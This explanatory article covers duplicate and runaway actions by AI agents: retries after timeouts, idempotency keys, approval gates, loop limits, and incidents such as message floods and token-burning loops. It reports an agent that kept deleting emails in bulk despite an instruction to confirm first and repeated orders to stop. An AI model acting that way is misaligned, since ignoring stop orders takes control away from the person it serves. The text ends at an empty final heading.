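# Duplicate and runaway actions by AI agents: retries, loops and repeated approval requests

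## What counts as a duplicate action, and what counts as a runaway?

Duplicate and runaway actions are faults in which an AI agent does something more often than anyone intended. An agent that pays the same bill twice has produced a duplicate, while one that keeps sending messages because nothing in its program makes it stop is a runaway. Neither fault began with AI. Engineers of payment systems and computer networks have dealt with repeated requests for decades, and stock exchanges and hospitals have checks for orders entered twice. But language models now send emails, charge cards and start software deployments, often with nobody watching the individual steps.

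An agent in a company's accounts department is instructed to pay a supplier's $1,200 invoice once. It may send the payment once, twice or forty times. Readers need to know what an agent consists of to see how that can happen.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text and cannot open a file or move money. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* gives the formula "agent = model + harness", where the harness is the ordinary program around the model. The harness provides the model with tools, which are functions such as "look up an invoice" or "send a payment", and runs a tool when the model's output contains a call to it.

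Willison's *How coding agents work* illustrates this with a question about the weather in San Francisco. The harness first adds a line to the model's input explaining how to request a weather report. The model then outputs a request that names the city. The harness extracts the request from that output, runs the function and adds the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) to the conversation. The model then answers the user based on this longer text.

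Larger agents work the same way with more rounds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

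In the invoice example, the model might first request the invoice, which the harness fetches. In the next round, the model requests a payment of $1,200 to the supplier, and the harness passes this request to the bank's payment service. The harness appends the confirmation it receives, and the model writes that it has paid the invoice.

As Willison explains, the model has no memory between these rounds, so the harness has to replay the whole conversation each time. The model's only evidence that the payment went out is therefore a line of text in its prompt. If a timeout message replaces the confirmation, the model has to produce its next step from an incomplete record. The closing message ends the loop, but nothing in the loop checks it against the bank account, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

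Fetching the invoice only reads data, whereas paying it is a write, a call with a side effect (a change outside the agent). Web engineers have long made this distinction. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, from a standard reference for web developers, calls a request "safe" if it leads to a read-only operation. (A server may still log the visit, but the sender did not ask for that change.) Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built both kinds of tool for a simulated company to count how often agents duplicate their actions. One billing tool lists a customer's charges and another creates a charge. One mail tool searches the Sent folder and another sends an email, which nobody can recall. Repeating a read wastes some time and money, but repeating a write may also repeat its side effect.

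### Counting duplicates

Suppose a task requires an action *r* times and the service executes it *x* times. If *x* is greater than *r*, there are *x* − *r* duplicates. The invoice needs to be paid once (*r* = 1), so two payments make one duplicate.

Li uses a definition of this form and adds another count, ℓ, for the effects still standing at the end. The difference between *x* and ℓ is that *x* includes anything the agent later undid. In Li's words, "a refunded double charge was still charged". A task succeeds if ℓ reaches the required number for every action and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. Exactly-once success demands, in addition, that *x* never exceeds the required number. Applied to the invoice, the definitions give these results:

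| What happens | *x* | ℓ | Task success | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment goes out | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| One payment goes out | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Two payments go out and both stand | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| Two payments go out and the supplier refunds one | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| One payment goes out and the supplier refunds it by mistake | 1 | 0 | no | no |

In the third row, the supplier has $2,400, but the task still counts as a success because the invoice did get paid. Anyone who measures only whether the agent finishes the job will miss this problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a similar gap in a task where an agent records an invoice. The researchers placed a small program between the agent and its tools to check the state of the outside service before allowing a retry.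 The program reduced duplicate writes, but the success rate alone would barely have shown this improvement because it was already high without the program.

Keeping both counts seems better because a low ℓ with a high *x* distinguishes an agent that makes errors and then corrects them from one that makes none. A refund corrects the final balance, which ℓ measures, but the company was short of $1,200 in the meantime, and somebody had to notice the error and ask for the money back. A second email to a customer can't be refunded at all.

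*x* counts executions, because the number of calls can be higher or lower than the number of times the action happens. If the agent sends three payment requests and the bank rejects two of them, *x* is 1 and there is no duplicate. If the agent sends one request, but the network delivers it twice and the service executes both copies, *x* is 2. A second payment of the same invoice still counts if its reference line is slightly different.

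Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which executions count as the same action. Li could do so because every test task specifies what should exist at the end, such as one announcement of the new software version on each of two social networks. Ordinary instructions such as "Pay the supplier" are less specific, so the agent has to infer *r*.

### Runaways

A runaway is an action that repeats with no effective limit to stop it. This definition follows *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of what it calls infinite agentic loops, which are paths through an agent program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or further agents "without an effective termination condition". The study treats loops as common and often legitimate, but unsafe when they can keep reaching operations that cost money or accumulate changes and no limit covers the repeating path.

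A program can have a limit and still run away if the limit isn't effective. Suppose the accounts agent may make forty tool calls but may also start helper agents, each with a fresh allowance of forty. It can then get around its own limit by passing work to helpers. Nous Research documents a design for its Hermes agent that avoids this problem by having the main agent and its subagents share one budget of iterations.

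The limit on how much text a model can take in at once does not reliably stop a loop either. Bolin describes how Codex automatically replaces a conversation that passes a set length with a shorter version so that the work can continue. This is useful for a long programming job, but it also lets a pointless loop go on.

A defect that allows a runaway is different from the runaway itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* looks for program paths that could repeat without limit, whether or not they ever have. The accounts agent might run for a year with such a path before an invoice in a format its tools cannot parse triggers the loop.

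A duplicate and a runaway can occur together, but either can occur alone. An agent that pays one invoice twice has made a duplicate payment, but it isn't a runaway. If it rereads the invoice all night, it is a runaway that costs money in model usage but makes no duplicate payment. A limit that stops runaways may do very little to prevent duplicates. Li's basic test harness, for example, allows an agent forty tool calls per task. If every call successfully paid the $1,200 invoice, the agent would pay out $48,000 before the limit stopped it.

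### Repetition that somebody wants

Plenty of repetition is correct, and some of it looks exactly like a fault.

Suppose the supplier makes the same delivery in March and in April and bills $1,200 each time. The two payments have the same payee, amount and bank account, but they are separate actions, each with *r* = 1, and an agent that makes only one of them has failed. A rule that blocks any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier would cause that failure. The invoice number distinguishes the payments, if they include it. Sometimes requests that look different are for the same debt, as when the supplier emails an invoice and later sends a copy by post. An agent that pays both has produced a duplicate.

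Polling, which means repeatedly checking whether something has finished, is also hard to classify. In Li's simulated company, a software deployment passes from queued to running to succeeded in about a minute, and an agent may call the status tool five times with identical arguments during that time. Each call only reads the status, so it doesn't start another deployment, and repeating it is useful because the status changes. A harness that refused identical calls would keep the agent from finding out that the deployment had finished. But polling can become a runaway if the deployment hangs and its status never changes, so the agent needs a limit on how long it polls.

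In the last case, an agent sends a customer the same reminder every Monday until the customer pays an overdue bill. Until then, *r* increases by one each Monday, so four reminders are correct after four Mondays. A second reminder on the same Monday is a duplicate, and so is the first one sent after the customer pays, because *r* has stopped increasing. If the agent checks for payment before each message, the series has an effective limit even without an end date. Without that check, nothing ends the series and it is a runaway, although people may take a while to notice because it sends only one message a week.

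In all of these cases, the tool call alone does not show whether the repeat is right. To judge that, you need to know what the person who gave the instruction wanted, or at least which debt, deployment or Monday the call belongs to.

### Where repetition starts

Unwanted repeats can start in four places. The network can deliver one request twice, and the program that sent it may get no sign of this. Either the harness or a workflow engine (a program that runs a series of steps and restarts those that fail) can automatically resend a request after a timeout. The model can request the action again, for instance after an error that doesn't show whether the first attempt took effect. Several agents or schedules can also have the same job, so two of them might each pay the same invoice.

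Much of this list predates agents. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016), a now-expired internet standards draft, distinguishes user retries, where someone presses a button again, from automatic retries by software and replays on the network. In an agent, the model retries in place of the user. In one of Li's recorded runs, gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, sent an email announcing a software release and received a server error, although the email had gone out. It sent the email again and reported the task as completed.

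Nottingham found that browsers and other web software did not consistently follow the rules on automatic retries, and concluded that an application where duplicates matter has to detect them itself. This applies to agents too, if anything more strongly, because a model cannot react to a repeat that never appears in its prompt.

### Idempotence and approval gates

Some actions are harmless to repeat. If an account is empty, running "set the balance to 50" twice leaves a balance of 50, while running "add 50" twice leaves 100. The first operation is idempotent, meaning that performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Formally, *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every starting value *x*. MDN's *Idempotent* applies the idea to web requests and explains that a sender who is unsure whether an idempotent request arrived can safely send it again.

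Every read-only request is idempotent, and so are many requests that change something. For example, deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once. Paying an invoice is like "add 50" in that a repeat has a further effect, unless the service can recognise the repeat, for example by an identifier sent with the request (an idempotency key). Idempotency doesn't protect changes made between the two attempts. If somebody else sets the balance to 80 after the first "set the balance to 50", the repeat overwrites their change.

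A common safeguard for actions that could cause harm is an approval gate, which pauses an action until a person or a policy allows it. With a gate on payments, the harness would hold the $1,200 transfer, show a reviewer the payee and the amount, and send the money only if the reviewer approves.

The harness needs a way to identify which calls to hold. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, describes labels that a tool's provider can use to mark it as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or able to reach outside systems. A harness might let a read-only call through and ask for confirmation before a destructive one. If the labels are missing, the default is to assume that the tool changes things, may destroy something and is not safe to repeat. The labels are only hints, and a dishonest provider can mark a tool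 that deletes files as read-only.

Even when providers label their tools honestly, the labels don't reliably show which calls are harmful to repeat. The project advises providers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something. A payment only adds an entry to a ledger, so a provider following this advice literally would mark the payment tool as non-destructive. A harness that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then ask before the agent deletes an old file, which is idempotent, but not before it pays the supplier a second time.

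## What has gone wrong when agents repeated themselves?

In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check its user in for a flight. He had it send him a news digest every morning, then gave it access to Apple's iMessage service. By his account in Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts too.

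Little else about the incident is public. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* reprints the full Bloomberg article, which doesn't give the cause or duration. Boyd later changed OpenClaw's code to add his own security patches, but he doesn't explain how he stopped the messages. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that the software is "simply not done yet" and that the main security breaches come from users who don't read its guidelines. Neither man's remarks show whether the model kept requesting new messages or the harness kept resending old ones. Boyd is also the only source for the figure of 500. Still, this is one of the better-documented cases, because he gave his name and a news organisation got a reply from the software's maker.

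Another OpenClaw user did describe how a runaway ended, in a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes. The user had told the agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails in bulk. A screenshot shows the user repeatedly telling it to stop while it carried on issuing commands. The user couldn't stop it from a phone, so ran to the computer that hosted it. As far as the screenshot shows, the agent didn't delete any email twice, but it was a runaway because neither the earlier instruction nor the orders to stop had any effect.

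### Agents that answer themselves

A different OpenClaw fault has a known cause. Remote OpenClaw, a third-party site about the software, describes a bug in version 3.22.0 that affected agents in group chats. The code that handled group messages did not check who had sent them. When the agent posted a reply, the program treated it as a new message and passed it to the model, which wrote another reply, and the cycle repeated. The group got a stream of messages, and the owner paid for each one. Nobody seems to have published evidence that Boyd's 500 messages had the same cause.

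OpenClaw's *Group messages* documentation describes a safeguard against such echoes. The software records the text it has already sent to the model in each session, so the agent's own messages don't trigger it again. But if someone deliberately sends an identical batch of messages, the software can skip it as an echo.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar problem on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Aident's vendor blog post *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?* relays a user's bug report of 7 August. Claude Code was watching a pull request (a proposed code change). It dealt with a colleague's comment and posted a reply through the user's own account. The monitor then presented this reply as another reviewer's comment, and Claude Code tried to deal with that too. The user saw this four times in one session. Aident suggests ignoring any comment that ends with Claude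 Code's automated-reply marker. This prevents another reply, but the user still pays for the model's turn because the check runs only after the comment has reached the session.

Loops of this kind can happen without a language model. On 15 January 2026, a bot in the GitHub repository of Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, kept adding a label to a bug report and removing it again. The page accumulated about 4,600 entries in less than a day. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, reproduced in frontpage, one commenter traced the loop to two ordinary automated workflows. One added the label, and the other removed it because its permission check wrongly found that the bot wasn't allowed to add it. The explanations the bot posted had the same wording every time, so probably no model wrote them, although several people in the discussion took the loop for an AI arguing with itself. Correcting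 the permission check seems to have ended the loop.

Another commenter in the same thread recalled two help desks that acknowledged each other's acknowledgements for about an hour and opened a few hundred tickets. If an agent replaced one of those desks, each round would cost more, and the loop could be harder to detect because a model can word every reply differently.

Boxmining's *OpenClaw WhatsApp messaging fix* is a first-hand account of an agent whose repeated requests were triggered by another person's messages. The agent's owner had moved it from WhatsApp to another messaging service and believed he had disconnected WhatsApp. While he slept, the agent tried to restore the WhatsApp connection, and every message from his girlfriend triggered a pairing request to her. A test with no incoming messages would not have shown this fault.

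### Loops that only run up a bill

Many reports concern coding agents that read the same text repeatedly. In YamazakiYasuhiro's *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor describes an agent that kept requesting lines 970 to 1029 of one file. The agent had just replaced a long conversation with a summary to save space. The user estimated that it made "dozens/hundreds" of reads and stopped it by hand after a few minutes. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that nothing else had stopped the agent and that the company was tracking the fault. It suggested choosing a specific model instead of the automatic setting, but didn't explain why the summary had led to the loop.

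The file was the same after the last read as before the first, and nobody outside the session received anything. The reads still cost money because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model in every round. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If the conversation has *C* tokens at the start and each read adds *d* more, then *n* rounds send the model

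*nC* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

If *C* is 50,000, each read adds 800 tokens, and the agent reads the file 200 times, the total is about 26 million tokens, although the 200 copies of the passage come to only 160,000. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill may grow more slowly than the token count. But the second term grows with the square of *n*, so a loop that runs twice as long costs more than twice as much unless the harness shortens the conversation.

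Summaries don't necessarily help. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, another thread on Cursor's forum, one user reports that an agent used over 100 million tokens in an endless search. A reply to an earlier question in the thread offers a likely cause of the summary loops. A helper agent may be able to hold much less text than the main agent, and part of that text cannot be shortened. The helper then has to summarise after every small step and makes no progress.

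Stopping a looping agent doesn't always end the loop. In *Agent stuck in a continuous loop*, a user stopped the agent, told it that it had been in a loop and asked it to continue, but it went straight back to the same steps. One plausible reason is that the model's context was still full of those steps.

Google's tools have had similar problems. In *Infinity request loop*, a user of Google's coding program Antigravity reports that the program kept resending one request and rereading the same files, whether the model was Google's or Anthropic's. This suggests the fault was in the harness, the software that runs the model, though one user's test isn't conclusive. In a better-known case, Google's Gemini model failed to fix a bug and wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, who leads AI products at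 Google, calling this an "annoying infinite looping bug". Gemini repeated only text, but a named employee confirmed the problem, which is rare for these incidents.

### Schedules and helpers

Other agents repeat themselves because a schedule keeps waking them. In *OpenFang idle tick bug*, suzuke describes activating a research agent once, forgetting it, and later finding that it had woken every minute since, or 1,440 times a day, with nothing to do. Restarting the program didn't help because it saved the list of active agents and started them again. suzuke found that the code ran any agent continuously if its settings included a maximum number of iterations, even though that setting looked like a limit. Eight of the thirty agents supplied with OpenFang had it.

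AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* tells a less convincing story about an unnamed developer. A command to check GitHub every 30 minutes supposedly ran 46 times in 26 hours while a second session was also running. The details don't fit together well, since the money is said to have been spent overnight, and the $6,000 covers both sessions rather than the loop alone. If the story is true, the agent ran the command roughly as often as the developer had asked, and the mistake was to set no end date or spending limit.

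Agents that start other agents can multiply faster than any schedule would start them. *The Slot Machine That Codes*, a blog post by the company NineTwoThree, describes a bug report that a user filed with Anthropic on 15 June 2026. In the report's title, the user blames faults in how Claude Code starts helpers for "infinite recursion, infinite token usage". The post also relays press accounts that a similar loop caused an outage on 2 June, after which Anthropic refunded affected users. A blog post is weak evidence for the cause of an outage, but anyone can look up the bug report by its public number, 68619.

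Some loops end without human help because the system has a time limit. Tunguz's *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop* describes two tasks that failed on 23 February when they reached a limit of exactly 600 seconds. At least one was stuck calling tools. Such incidents are probably much more common than the published ones, since people have little reason to write about a task that fails after ten minutes.

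### Where the $47,000 story comes from

The best-known agent loop is one of the hardest to verify. In the usual version, two of the four agents in a market-research system asked each other for clarification for eleven days, and the company found out from a $47,000 bill. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a post on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. The news site Tech Startups repeated the story in November 2025 and added roles for each of the four agents, such as research or verification, that were not in the original. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy.

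ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company developing a product to prevent this kind of loss, and warns that the account is promotional. The model costs were $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, after which the team stopped the loop. These add up to $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 of the famous total unexplained. There may be an innocent explanation, such as costs that the weekly figures exclude, but no invoice or log is available to check.

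The story is still repeated despite these problems. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* presents it as fact, next to a Claude Code loop from July 2025 that supposedly cost between $16,000 and $50,000, a range too wide to have come from a bill. *Claude Code v2.1.172* attributes the $47,000 to a financial services team that had 23 helper agents and got the bill after three days. *The Tokenocalypse*, from another vendor, Septim Labs, also attributes it to Claude's helper agents. These could be separate incidents with the same cost, but it is more likely that the figure from one story has been attached to others. Counting each version as a separate incident would probably count one unverified loss two or three times.

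### The missing double payments

Agents that pay for something twice are a standard example in writing about this subject, but actual incidents are hard to find. In *Your agent just learned to spend money*, Alderson (2026) describes a shopping agent that charges a customer's card, gets a timeout, then retries and charges the card again. Alderson calls the failure hypothetical, and the post comes from Inngest, which sells software for running such steps reliably.

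Ordinary payment software does fail like this. In FloatMe's *Runbook*, a finance company's internal guide to duplicate subscription payments, the system sends its payment processor a request to collect a fee and the processor responds slowly. The system times out and tries again, although the first charge has gone through. FloatMe lists this as the most common cause of its duplicates and notes that they cluster around the processor's slow periods. An agent that calls the same processor faces the same delays, so Alderson's example is realistic even if it isn't a report of a real event.

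One reason for the lack of cases may be that few agents have been allowed to move money by themselves. The agent in GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) helped a donor give to a charity, but the donor still had to confirm the details in a secure form. Another reason may be that a double charge is easy to mistake for an ordinary billing error. A customer who sees two identical charges will probably ask for a refund without learning that an agent made them.

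### Why there is no incident rate

Most of what is known comes from users who were annoyed or had lost money, and from companies with a remedy to sell. Both have reasons to report the dramatic cases. Users often see only the repeated output and the bill, while the company that runs the software keeps the logs that could show whether the model or the harness was responsible. Nobody has investigated any incident on this list the way the US securities regulator investigated Knight Capital, the broker whose trading system flooded the market with unintended orders in 2012. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents running continuously on an isolated server, also describes "limited empirical grounding" about which failures emerge in practice.

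The published incidents show that such loops happen in widely used products, and that missing sender checks and badly designed schedules can cause them. They can't show how often loops happen, because they include only a few of the duplicates and not the total number of actions that agents carried out. Counts of loop defects in agent programs, like the one in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, don't provide a rate either, because a defect may never lead to an incident.

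Sometimes a report gives the total number of actions but not the number of duplicates. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that an agent from Coupa, a maker of purchasing software, prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, with a person or a separate system approving their release. Coupa's announcement, as PYMNTS reports it, doesn't say how many payments the agent prepared twice or how many the approval step caught. That number would allow readers to calculate a rate for at least one agent, although the rate would measure mistakes before approval, not money paid out twice.

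## Why does a retry become a second action?

When the model requests payment of the $1,200 invoice, the harness passes the request to a network client, code that handles connections, and the client sends it to the bank. The bank queues the request, moves the money, records the payment and sends a confirmation back through the client and the harness to the model.

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide by Amazon's engineers in the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that a client waiting for confirmation ties up memory and connections, so programmers set a maximum wait, called the timeout. Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout so that the other 99.9% of requests finish within it. About one request in a thousand then times out on an ordinary day, and some of those still take effect.

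### What a timeout hides

Suppose the client gives up after 30 seconds and the harness tells the model that the payment timed out. The network may have lost the request, in which case no money has moved. The bank may have paid, with only the confirmation going missing. Or the request may still be waiting in the bank's queue. The model's prompt contains the same line in each case, so the payment has an unknown outcome. What the agent does next leads to different results:

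| What happened to the first request | Payments if the agent sends it again | Payments if the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost it | 1 | 0 |
| The bank carried it out, but the network lost the confirmation | 2 | 1 |
| It is still in the bank's queue | 2 | 1 |

Li tested whether agents could tell if a timed-out request had taken effect, using pairs of simulated situations that differed only in that respect. The agent's first step after the timeout was the same in 87% of the pairs, compared with 82% when the same situation was run twice. The agents evidently had no information about whether the request had taken effect.

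An error message from the bank can be just as ambiguous, because a server may move the money and then fail while preparing its reply. A request that covers several items may also be only partly completed. If the agent asks the bank to pay ten invoices in one batch and the request times out, the bank may have paid only the first five.

Cancelling a request may not stop the action. Model Context Protocol advises a sender to cancel a request that times out and stop waiting for the answer, but a cancellation can't bring back money that has already left the account. It may also fail to reach every machine working on the request. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's book on running reliable services, gives an example with three servers. Server A allows ten seconds for a request to server B. B takes eight seconds to start, then asks server C for help and mistakenly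 allows it a fresh twenty seconds. C starts five seconds later, when A has already given up. Google uses the example to discuss wasted computing time and advises passing on only the time that remains. If C moves money, though, the result is a late commit, an action that takes effect after the sender has stopped waiting for it.

### Why the sender has to choose

A sender that gets no answer can follow one of two simple rules: never repeat the request, which engineers call at-most-once delivery, or keep sending it until a confirmation arrives, which they call at-least-once delivery. In the table above, giving up leaves the invoice unpaid if the network lost the request, and sending again pays it twice in the other two cases. No rule based on the timeout message alone gives exactly one payment in every row, because the message is the same in all of them.

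The better rule depends on the harm each mistake does. Sending a status update twice to an internal dashboard is harmless, so retrying makes sense. For the invoice, giving up is probably safer, since a supplier will complain about a missing payment sooner than about an extra one. Similarly, the Amazon Builders' Library describes calls with side effects as unsafe to retry unless the service makes repeats harmless.

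### Checking before sending again

An agent can also ask the bank for a list of recent payments and send the invoice payment again only if the list doesn't contain it. This read-back works well if the bank's list is up to date and the network lost either the request or the confirmation, but not if the request is still in the queue.

The mistake looks reasonable in one of Li's recorded runs. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its request to publish the post timed out. It listed the recent posts, published the announcement again, listed the posts once more and reported the task as completed. The original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice.

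Read-backs can also miss actions that have already happened. Many services copy new records to a separate index before a search can find them. In Li's simulated company, a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. One social network's list of posts can be three minutes behind, and another network has no such list.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models decide whether to retry, starts from the fact that a "not found" answer fits three cases: the request failed for good, it is still running, or it succeeded but isn't visible yet. An ordinary retry creates a duplicate in the last two cases, though the risk isn't necessarily two in three, because the cases aren't equally common. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat has no further effect, or if the evidence rules out that the first attempt is still running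 or took effect. By that standard, an agent that resends after a plain "not found" has made an unsupported decision even if it turns out well.

### Why more checking can't guarantee one payment

Checking more often or waiting longer before resending can't guarantee that a retry won't become a second action, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Li proves this (Proposition 1) for writes that have a further effect each time and that the service can't recognise as repeats.

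Li compares a case in which the first request never takes effect with one in which it takes effect late, at a time δ after the timeout. In both cases, the read-back shows a payment only after a lag λ. Suppose a recovery policy acts only on what it observes, and always completes the task within a time *T* of the timeout when the first request never takes effect. Then any such policy produces a duplicate when the first request takes effect late with a delay δ greater than *T* + λ.

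If the first request never takes effect, only another request can pay the invoice, so the policy must send one by *t*₀ + *T*. If the first request is late instead, it still hasn't taken effect before *t*₀ + *T*, so every read-back until then gives the same answer as if the network had lost it. With the same information, the policy takes the same steps and sends another payment by *t*₀ + *T*. That payment goes through, and the original one does too at *t*₀ + δ.

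Choosing at random doesn't help, since the same random choices lead to the same steps in both worlds. Dropping the fixed deadline doesn't help either if the policy always finishes eventually, because it still has to resend at some point and the original request may take effect after that. Li's condition is stricter than the proof needs. The late payment stays invisible until *t*₀ + δ + λ, so a duplicate follows whenever δ + λ is greater than *T*. With a slower read-back, shorter delays therefore cause duplicates too.

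In the invoice case, if the bank's list is two minutes behind (λ = 2 minutes) and the agent always settles a timed-out payment within five minutes (*T* = 5 minutes), the proposition covers any delay of more than seven minutes after the timeout.

| Time | What the agent does and observes | If the network lost the first request | If the first request is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Sends the payment | No payment | Request enters the queue |
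| 10:00:30 | Gets a timeout (*t*₀) | No payment | Still in the queue |
| 10:01:00 | Checks the list and finds nothing | No payment | Still in the queue |
| 10:03:00 | Checks again and finds nothing | No payment | Still in the queue |
| 10:03:10 | Sends the payment again and gets a confirmation | One payment | One payment |
| 10:09:00 | Has already reported the invoice as paid | One payment | Two payments |
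| 10:11:00 | A new check would show the final total | One payment | Two payments |

The agent was right to allow for the two-minute lag before its second check, but it counted the two minutes from the timeout. The lag starts when the payment happens, and the agent couldn't know when that would be. Li found agents making the same mistake when they waited before resending.

A known limit on the delay solves the problem. If the bank promises that no request takes effect more than four minutes after the timeout, the agent can wait until 10:06:30 (four minutes plus the two-minute lag) and trust the list. This adds six minutes to every payment with an unknown outcome. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li, and a guessed limit can cause long waits and still be too short. In an experiment with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, an assumed limit of one hour was long enough in only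 82% of cases, although the average task took about 50 simulated minutes.

An agent can also ask for help instead of finishing the job alone. In the LinkedIn scenario, OpenAI's gpt-6-astra met the same timeout, listed the posts, and then asked a human operator. The operator could see what had happened to the request, and the announcement appeared only once. The proposition also doesn't apply to services that recognise a repeated request by its idempotency key.

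The proposition rules out a guarantee against duplicates, but duplicates can still be rare. If a bank finishes nearly every request within a minute, an agent that waits ten minutes before it checks will rarely pay twice. How much the proposition matters therefore depends on how long real services leave requests in progress, which a simulation with invented delays can't measure.

### Duplicates without an error

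Redelivery can duplicate an action without a timeout to warn the agent. Some systems that carry messages between machines follow the at-least-once rule themselves and send a message again if the receiver doesn't acknowledge it. If the acknowledgement goes missing, the bank gets two copies of the agent's single payment request and may carry out both, while the agent sees one ordinary confirmation.

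Li points out that only an idempotency key sent with the original request can prevent an extra charge. Without a key, an agent could still list the charges after every successful payment and ask for a refund if it found an extra one.

### How retries multiply

Several layers of an agent system may retry independently, with no information about each other. Network clients often retry by default. *Retries*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, describes a client that makes up to three attempts and retries when a connection times out.

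Suppose the harness also makes up to three attempts, and the model requests the payment up to three times before it gives up. Each request from the model leads to three attempts by the harness, and each of those leads to three by the client. The bank can receive

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

If the bank carries out every request but no confirmation arrives in time, it pays $32,400 for a $1,200 invoice, while the model's prompt shows only three attempts. This is the worst case, since the first confirmation received would normally end the retries. But even one retry by the client can cause a duplicate, and the model's prompt may never show it, because the harness reports a normal payment if the second attempt succeeds.

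When several layers of a system retry, the attempts at each layer generally multiply. In an example from Amazon Builders' Library, five layers with three tries each increase the load on a database 243 times. In Google's example, three layers each make three retries, which produces 64 requests because each layer makes four attempts including the first. Anyone calculating the total for an agent system should check whether a setting counts retries or all attempts. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends retrying at only one level.

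Retries can also overload the service that receives them, a problem engineers call a retry storm. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100 of them, and their senders try again a second later. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then rejects 300 in the next second. As the load keeps growing, the server may crash, and its work then moves to other servers, which can also fail. The storm may continue even after new traffic falls to 9,000 requests a second, because the retries alone can keep the server busy. Waiting longer between attempts helps, and so does a random delay that keeps clients from all retrying at the same time.

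A rejected request has no side effect, so a retry storm can pass without producing duplicates. Slow replies are more dangerous because, as queues grow, more requests time out while still waiting, and each retry adds a copy of a request that may still take effect. Agents are therefore most likely to face unknown outcomes when a service is already overloaded and many of them are probably retrying at the same time.

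### Crashes between an action and its record

Long jobs often run on a workflow engine, which records each finished step so that the job can continue after a crash without repeating completed steps. But when a step makes a payment, the bank moves the money slightly before the engine records the step as complete. If the machine crashes in between, the engine has no record of the payment and starts the step again. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this the "commitment gap".

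Recording the step as complete before making the payment doesn't solve the problem. If a crash happens in between, the engine has marked the step complete but the supplier hasn't been paid. Either order can fail because the payment is stored in the bank's database and the step's record in the engine's, and no single write updates both.

*Activity Definition*, a page in the documentation of Temporal, a company that makes such an engine, says that a step with retries "will be observed as completed exactly once" but may execute several times. In its example, a worker (the machine running the step) finishes the job and crashes just before reporting back, so the engine runs the step again. In a payment system, the customer may then pay twice, and Temporal's history would show one completed payment while the bank's shows two.

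Temporal also can't directly detect a worker crash. It waits for a set time and then assumes that the step has stopped, so it has the same uncertainty as a client whose request has timed out. If a payment is merely slow, Temporal may start it again while the original is still running. Temporal's *Life Without Idempotency* explains that the engine retries a step until it succeeds by default. With retries turned off, it instead guarantees that a step runs at most once, according to a reply in *Execution Guarantees of Activities*, a thread on the company's forum.

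A retry repeats the whole step, so the size of the step also matters. If one step looks up the invoice, pays it and saves a receipt, and the save fails because the disk is full, the engine repeats all three actions, including the payment. Temporal suggests dividing such a step into smaller ones, so that a failure to save the receipt repeats only the saving. The payment can still be repeated if its step fails after the money is sent but before the engine records that the step finished.

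AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes an engine that lets programmers choose between the two delivery rules. By default, the engine starts a step without waiting for confirmation that it has recorded the start, and reruns the step after an interruption. For card payments, the documentation recommends the other setting, in which the engine confirms that it has recorded the start before running the step. If a crash follows, the engine reports an interruption and doesn't rerun the step, provided the programmer has also turned off retries. This combination guarantees that the step runs at most once, not "exactly once" as the page says, because a crash after the engine records the start but before the charge goes out leaves the customer uncharged. A person or another program still has to find out whether the charge went through.

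### What a language model adds

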